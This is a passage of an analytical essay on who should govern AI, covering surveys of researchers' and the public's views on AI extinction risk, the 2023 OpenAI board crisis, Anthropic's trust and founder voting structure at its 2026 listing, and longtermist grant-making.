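The usual argument from such numbers is that people with similar lives overlook the same costs. Young graduates may think too little about elderly patients waiting for a new medicine, or about people like Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. His main concern about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also has a claim to be heard, even if strangers would have made the right decision without him.

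Longtermists can reply that AI engineers, civil servants and investors don't resemble the public either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Investors are unelected, and their influence is proportional to their money.

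This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude longtermists and leave the decisions to AI companies, but it doesn't entitle longtermists to make those decisions themselves. It also works badly when the comparison is with civil servants. They are unrepresentative too, but their legitimacy doesn't depend on resembling the country, because they carry out the decisions of politicians whom voters can remove. Longtermists could use the same defence only if they worked under the same supervision.

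### What AI researchers expected in 2024

An obvious alternative to the longtermists is the much larger group of scientists who work on AI. AI Impacts, a research group with roots in the same community as MIRI, has surveyed these scientists four times, most recently in December 2024. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026.

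The best-known question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording from the 2023 edition, when the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. These numbers are not directly comparable with the tournament's estimates of extinction, because people could survive permanent disempowerment.

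The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The 51% amounts to about 760 people, or 4% of those invited, and the people who didn't respond may think differently. Self-selection can have a strong effect. Before a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, audience members answered a very similar question, and their median answer was the range from 40% to 60%.

It is unclear which way self-selection skewed the researchers' answers. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer surveys about AI's future, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised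 the 2023 edition. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responded to criticism of the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate it.

Even a perfect sample would not show a consensus. A quarter of the researchers put the probability at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argues that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts agree on nothing. One of his readers replied that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same response, which is to try to make the risk far smaller. This is right about safety research, which is fairly cheap, but less convincing about measures that would leave many people worse off. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the delay was worthwhile only if the risk was above 1.25%, so the researchers would disagree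 about it.

The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Many researchers therefore take the risk seriously but do not want the slowdown that many longtermists propose. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which longtermists have funded for years.

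Most of these researchers also worry about other dangers before extinction. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about fraud, but these findings suggest that the circle of nonprofits that Mother Jones says has "near-monopolized" the term "AI safety" has different priorities from most of the field.

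There is little evidence from after the incidents of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October and that nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the 40% figure does not show that opinion has changed since 2024.

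### Are mainstream researchers a safer guide?

In the 2024 survey, about half the respondents gave extinction or something comparable at least a one in ten chance. People who would rather rely on mainstream researchers than on longtermists often assume that the researchers are calmer about the danger, and this result undermines that assumption. Events have also undermined their assumption that the researchers are more realistic about the timing.

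The researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. But OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

The survey's other dates should also have made readers cautious. AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But the answer for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2098. The 2054 date for mathematics doesn't fit well with 2042 either, because machines that did every task better than people would presumably already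 surpass mathematicians. Researchers who know in detail how AI works may never have had to think through when it would reach such milestones.

One bad forecast doesn't discredit a whole profession. Half the respondents expected such a result before 2054, and its early arrival surprised most other forecasters too. But the direction of the error matters if "safer" means less likely to leave society unprepared. A government that had planned around 2054 would have had almost no time to adjust. If AI had instead progressed more slowly than expected, the government would have wasted money and perhaps held back useful products.

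So mainstream researchers' forecasts about timing deserve no special trust. As the tournament results showed, their error on mathematics is very weak evidence about extinction, and it is no reason to replace their 10% with a longtermist's higher figure. But critics can no longer dismiss the longtermists simply by saying that the real experts expected none of this for decades.

### What the public fears

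Three polls asked Americans about AI and the end of humanity. In October 2025, YouGov, polling for Yahoo News, asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, Public First, polling online for Politico, asked 2,064 adults a similar question about risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how concerned adults were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

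| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Moderate, significant or almost certain risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

The table doesn't establish a rising trend, because the share also rises as the answer commits the respondent to less. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably call that a moderate risk and be very concerned about it, without thinking it likely. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", an even weaker claim. The 63% consists of 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one.

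Timing may have added to the alarm, since Public First began its interviews five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when warnings from the company's staff were leading the news. Forlini cites this poll in suggesting that hostility to AI has grown since the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, but a single poll taken as the attacks were beginning cannot show a change. On a broader question, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

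In the Politico poll, about 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In a group with the effective altruists' balance of left and right, about 69% would see such a risk, only six points more than in the country as a whole. The movement's politics therefore explain little of its concern about extinction.

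### Slow, pause or stop

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but how many want a halt depends heavily on the choices pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it.

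The highest figure for a pause is also the hardest to interpret. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. It links to the newspaper's video about the poll but does not give the questions, sample or dates. Austin describes the pause as covering both AI development and the building of data centres. Common Dreams reports a separate Associated Press poll in which about 60% wanted limits on new data centres and worried about local water and electricity prices. A person could support the Journal's pause for those reasons without fearing extinction. Politico also reports a figure of 63%, but it measures perceived risk.

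Support for regulation is firmer. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Because the question includes a drawback, the result is more informative than asking only whether people want AI to be safe. But the question doesn't include higher prices, delayed medicines or Chinese competition, and mentioning any of these might reduce the majority.

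A poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were much more evenly divided, so the public is closer to the longtermists on this question than the researchers were, although the surveys were nearly two years apart.

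### Does the public now share the longtermists' worry?

In one sense, longtermist organisations clearly represent the public's views. A majority of Americans think that AI might destroy humanity, and they already thought so in October 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Officials who call this fear the obsession of a small sect are wrong about who holds it.

The public's worry is different, however. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. These answers don't imply any particular concern for the far future.

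It is also unclear how firmly people hold these beliefs. In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk changed about a millionfold depending on the answer format. At the end of 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, though more than half had just told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the same YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users said they found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These results suggest that most people who feared AI were not yet firmly demanding action on it. They don't show that the fear was insincere, since many people smoke while believing that smoking may kill them.

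Longtermists can't treat the public's agreement as independent confirmation either. Most people can't examine an AI system themselves, and what they know about the danger comes from journalists, films and the warnings of AI researchers and executives. Theusch, for example, brought up *The Terminator*. If the public became worried because experts warned them, treating their worry as separate evidence would count the experts' evidence twice.

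### Whom people trust to govern AI

The polls offer much less support for the idea that public fear of AI gives authority to those who warn about it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. Since 73% in the same poll were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must hold both views (73 + 74 − 100). Several of those leaders, including Dario Amodei, had recently warned the public about this danger.

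Doubts about the leaders' honesty explain only part of this. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% considered the warnings a marketing strategy. Even sincere people may have conflicts of interest. An executive who says a product might kill everyone but continues to build it gives the public a reason to want someone else in charge.

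Most people want the government to oversee AI, but they have a low opinion of the people who run it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage it. These results don't show that the public would rather have experts from a nonprofit in charge, because people can dislike both parties and still want elected officials to decide.

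The published results from these polls don't measure trust in METR, Coefficient Giving or the effective altruism movement, so they provide no direct evidence that the public would accept such organisations' authority. The closest result is the 86% support for independent safety standards, which is encouraging for outside evaluators. However, the question did not specify who would write the standards, who would check them or what "independent" meant. Respondents who pictured a federal agency might object to a nonprofit that depends on AI companies for access and on a few foundations for money.

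People can likewise accept a warning without wanting whoever gave it to take charge. Residents of a town may believe a retired engineer who says their dam is about to fail, and want the council to repair it at once, without wanting the engineer to run the council. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is as alarmed about AI as many longtermists, complained in September that the public had had "virtually no input" into its development. He was attacking the rich people who control the industry, but a foundation that made the decisions in their place would face the same complaint.

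Pollsters could test consent more directly by describing an evaluator's funding, staff and proposed powers, then asking whether it should be able to stop the release of a model. They could ask a second, randomly chosen group the same question about a federal agency. If people supported the evaluator only when told that Congress had appointed it and could dismiss its leaders, that would suggest its authority depended more on Congress than on its own expertise.

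## Control from the boardroom at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have each given a small, unelected group the power to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. A charity controls OpenAI, and a trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive. Within a week he had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board.

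### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its directors therefore chose their own successors, and the law required them to pursue its stated purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first. Humanity cannot sue over neglect of such a duty, so in practice the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it was based, were responsible for holding the directors to their purpose.

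By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit's board controlled. Investors could earn profits up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI warned investors that they would be wise to think of their money as a donation. Microsoft invested billions on these terms without getting a vote on the board.

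Three of the nine directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them. That left six in November.

| Director | Position | Known ties to effective altruism | Voted to remove Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None | No |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | None | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Indirect: a director of Asana, Moskovitz's software company | Yes |
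| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded her research centre | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | A trustee of the charity that ran the Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes |

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had also been a director, from 2017 to 2021. Two of the six directors had clear ties to the movement, and a third had a tie that would count only under a very wide definition.

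### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors voted to dismiss Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. The board then had six members, so four votes was the smallest possible majority. A full board of nine would have required five.

The directors had the legal right to do this, but they had barely prepared for what followed. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff all pressed for Altman's return, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, and many of the staff owned valuable shares in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs and said their colleagues could join them. About 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter condemning the dismissal and threatening to leave.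 Sutskever was among them, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the vote. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat and D'Angelo kept his.

A board that dismisses a chief executive can't make the other staff stay. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with hardly anyone in it. They would also have had less influence over AI than before the dismissal, because Microsoft has no charter that puts humanity first. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the Harvard Law Review, treats the chief executive's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments despite its unusual structure. It attributes the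 return to a powerful investor, which was also a supplier, and an irreplaceable workforce.

### Why they did it

The directors' announcement gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, but Toner gave some in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the other directors. It accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

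The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or its finances. They found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

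OpenAI had an obvious interest in reporting that safety was not the cause, and it announced Altman's return to the board along with the findings. But the explanation matches what the directors said on the day they removed him, before anyone had a reason to change it. The law professor Jesse Fried and the researcher Idan Reiter, however, write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that the directors apparently acted at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety-focused mission required it. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a chief executive who misleads the board about safety procedures both fails in candour and creates a safety problem.

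The vote is weak evidence for the view, held by many in the technology industry at the time, that effective altruism was to blame. Two of the four directors had no direct ties to the movement, and one of those two supplied the longest list of complaints. Boards of ordinary companies also dismiss executives they don't trust. Ideology may better explain why the directors were willing to risk so much. The New York Times reported that when executives warned that the company could collapse, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Few directors of an ordinary company would say that. But she did not need longtermism to reach this view, because OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. According to news reports, the board also asked Dario Amodei about a merger with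 Anthropic, but no merger followed.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had once been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's experiment but no longer believed self-governance could reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called on governments to regulate. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned, replied in the same magazine that the review had not supported Toner and McCauley's claims about him.

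### What the foundation kept

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, and completed a different restructuring that October. The business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*.

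The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake that would normally require it to persuade other shareholders, but it appoints every director and can veto major transactions. On paper, it could have the chief executive dismissed at any time through the directors it appoints. Its Safety and Security Committee can also block any company action that affects safety or security. Fried and Reiter explain that the directors must ignore investors' interests entirely on those subjects.

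In practice, the foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. By Fried and Reiter's count, the foundation has put all but one of its directors on the company's board. Whitehead notes that many of them joined after Altman's return, and so owe their seats to the outcome of the 2023 crisis. They might still restrain the company, but any disagreement between the foundation and the company would have to start among the same people.

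The foundation's wealth also depends on the company's success. In October 2025 its stake was worth about $130 billion, so a safety decision that halved the company's value would cost the foundation about $65 billion it could otherwise have given to charity.

OpenAI was still private in late November 2026 and expected to list its shares in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. Paul Christiano, who is at least as worried about AI as the directors who left in 2023, has one vote on the foundation's board.

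### Anthropic's trust

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its structure, told TheWrap in *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could see it happening.

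Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before the crisis, and they chose to combine a public benefit corporation with a separate trust. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, can remove them and often pay them partly in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives these as the reasons directors normally serve shareholders. The trust is meant to free some directors from this dependence on shareholders. Its trustees elect and remove those directors through the trust's single Class T share, which cannot be sold and has no economic value, so they gain nothing from it when Anthropic's share price rises.

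Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Under the rules announced then, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as the old OpenAI board did. Shareholders and the public have no vote. At least two of the first five had ties to effective altruism: Christiano, who left in 2024, and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

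The trust's membership has since become more conventional. In October 2026 it added Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He joined the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, leads a global health organisation and was once a managing director of GiveWell, so the trust still has a link with effective altruism, but through the part of the movement that funds global health work such as malaria nets. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

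The trust cannot give orders to the company's managers. Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they have to rely on the directors they elected, or replace them with others who may act differently.

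### Seven founders and one share

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a share offering. The shares closed at $97.17 that day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

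Buyers got a full share of any profits and rather little power. There are five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, others | Yes | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | Generally none |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | No | 50.1% on general matters |
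| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
| E | Employees | No | Special matters only |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from one Class F share, and issuing more ordinary shares does not dilute it. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and the majority decides. So four founders can direct more than half the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Someone who bought 1% of the Class A shares would get about half a per cent of the vote.

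The founders' power is much larger than their financial stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares. At the offering price, they are worth $141 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation.

Anthropic justified this in the prospectus by describing the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic also warned investors that decisions might conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports a further warning that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

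The founders' share disappears once most of them have left, and the board then splits into three groups that serve overlapping three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The overlapping terms slow a hostile takeover, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting. Once the founders' share is gone, the trust would be the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world, so the founders would make the most important decisions.

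### Who wins a vote of four to three

The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story about the filing. Shareholders elect three more, and the founders decide those elections because they have 50.1% of the votes. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust's power is therefore weaker than the majority control that most reports describe.

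The 3–3–1 count and the consent rule come from the Associated Press's reading of the filing. Other press accounts of the prospectus also report that the trust's directors form a majority and that the founders' share does not elect them, but they don't explain the seventh seat.

Suppose the trust's three directors want to dismiss the chief executive and the founders' three want to keep him.

| Seventh director | For dismissal | Against | Result |
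|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's directors | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| Sides with the founders' directors | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | He stays |

The trust can therefore win only if the seventh director, whom the founders' committee accepted, sides against the founders. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't replace them without the committee's consent. The founders seem equally unable to replace a seventh director who sides with the trust, because their share does not cover that seat. Whoever holds the seat is unusually secure, and the most important moment in a conflict may come years earlier, when the two sides agree on who will fill it.

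A tied board cannot stop managers from doing things that don't need its approval. Managers can usually train and release a model without a board vote, so a 3–3 split would leave them free to continue. The same split would block a merger if it needed the board's approval.

The trust's own directors may also disagree with it. They owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and they don't have to vote as the trustees would. If one of the three sided with the founders, the motion would fail even if the seventh director supported it. The trust could replace its dissenting director afterwards, though perhaps too late. Abstentions, however, could help the trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors. If they held two of the founders' three seats and both had to abstain from a vote on Dario's job, the trust's three directors would win 3–2 even if the seventh director opposed them.

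Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's formal power to elect most of the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can deny the trust that majority in practice.

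Since 2023, Anthropic's rules have also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers, or remove those powers altogether, without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026 before the founders' share became public, call this a "kill switch" and see it as protection for investors. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside investors can no longer reach one by themselves, while the founders are already more than halfway to one. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, which would mean the provision now mostly protects the founders.

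### The tests applied

Neither company passes the test of consent. Anthropic's new shareholders knew the terms when they bought, but the rest of the public, who share the risk, did not agree to them. The first-day rise in the share price is not evidence that investors approve of the trust, because the price could equally have risen if they expected the trust never to cost them anything. OpenAI comes a little closer to passing, because the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California forced it to keep the foundation in control.

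The same officials give OpenAI some accountability. They can take the foundation to court if it abandons its purpose, although they are unlikely to challenge a technical judgement about a model. At Anthropic, the people who can object are mostly insiders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest, and directors owe no duty to the public itself. In 2023 Anthropic also gave itself and large, long-standing groups of stockholders the power to enforce the trust's terms. Someone harmed by a Claude model might sue over the harm, but could not ask a court to make the trustees do their job.

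Public companies have to disclose more than private ones. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Anthropic's incentive to be open, now that investors will be asking questions, could be as powerful as anything in its formal structure. Disclosure helps outsiders judge the founders' decisions, but outsiders still can't change those decisions.

The OpenAI directors of 2023 were in a position to judge whether Altman was honest with them, since he dealt with them directly. But they misjudged how staff and investors would react, and held no full inquiry. Under Brennan's competence principle, a dismissal without a hearing looks badly made even if Altman deserved it. At Anthropic, the founders understand AI very well but have a financial interest in the company, while the trustees have no such interest but know more about central banking, security, health and physics. Their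 knowledge prepares them well to choose sensible directors, but less well to recognise when a model is dangerous.

The founders also have the conflict of interest that the trust was designed to avoid. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* puts their fortunes at about $20 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80%, but that would still leave each with about $4 billion, and they may want more money so that they can give more away. The columnist worries more about groupthink, because former employees said that Anthropic's view of existential risk was hard to contradict.

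Amodei's public statements and Anthropic's prospectus already differ in emphasis. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that models are safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic plans to use its AI to improve its AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it does not, and will not slow frontier development alone. These positions are compatible if Anthropic never has to choose between taking the time it needs for safety and keeping up with its rivals. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

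Altman was reinstated, but his dismissal had side effects that could not be undone. Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the most safety-minded people at OpenAI, later left to found their own AI companies. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, also resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. The control held by Anthropic's founders is harder for outsiders to reverse. Shareholders cannot vote it away, and if the founders prove to be poor stewards, the public has to wait for them to leave or for a government to step in.

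### Guardians and shareholders

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier case in which self-appointed guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission that sharply conflicted with profit. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an eleven-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors and looked after the brand's "social mission". For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that in 2008 they saved a factory in Vermont from closure. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave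 the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently, so the directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push against intervention. Fried and Reiter think the guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentive tied to good results. They predict that few companies will choose such a structure again unless investors can end it.

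This argument rests on two failures, and the one at Ben & Jerry's came after twenty fairly quiet years. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. It is also unclear whether the attempt to dismiss Altman left OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows how the company would have behaved if the board had done nothing. The warning about practical power is still sound. In both cases the guardians had a legal right to decide but far too little support from the people they needed to carry out the decision.

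Defenders of guardians can argue that a trust whose members have a written duty to humanity and no financial stake looks better than the alternatives. An ordinary company's directors answer to investors, whom the public did not choose either, and an investor who loses money when a release is delayed has little reason to protect strangers. At many technology companies, the directors don't even answer to most of the investors. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, in the same way.

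Independence from investors is an improvement only if the guardians use it well. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times notes that shareholder activists had raised such issues for years and that the company had resisted them. The founder's control protected the company from investors who were asking it to do less harm. Special shares protect their holders' aims, whether good or bad, and Anthropic's founders are asking the public to trust that their aims will remain good.

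The best evidence in the Anthropic founders' favour so far is that they refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. A LexBlog commentary notes that OpenAI, which had the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist, and attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership rather than to corporate form. That explanation is creditable to the leaders but reflects rather badly on the structure, which was supposed to make such conviction unnecessary.

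Trustees have a much stronger claim to hold a product back than to release one. Anyone may decline to sell what they have made, and a company that withholds a model gives no orders to anyone outside it. Its investors lose money, but they accepted that risk when they bought the shares. Customers go without a product they had no right to demand. Withholding a product requires no public mandate, so the complaint that trustees are unelected has little force when they do it.

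The complaint has more force when a board approves a system than when it refuses one. If Anthropic's board approves a system that could cause a catastrophe, everyone bears the risk, and no outsider can appeal to the trustees or vote them out. A refusal by one company may also achieve little. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into whatever business the careful ones give up. Stopping a dangerous technology, rather than one company's version of it, requires someone to bind the other companies too, and a private trust has no right to do that.

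## Influence through grants, staff and outside evaluators

Only a government can impose rules on every AI company, so people who want safer or slower development have to persuade officials. Longtermist donors began funding that effort before most politicians took much interest in AI. They have supported think tanks, the salaries of congressional staff, and nonprofits that now inspect AI companies from the inside.

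### Where the grants went

By September 2025 Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving later that year, had directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). That is at most about 8% of the more than $4 billion it has directed since 2014. The grants that critics dislike most are smaller and went to organisations that advise governments or supply them with staff. The main ones appear in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025).

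| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, Georgetown University | 2019 | $55 million | Launching the centre |
| CSET | 2021 | $42 million | Further support |
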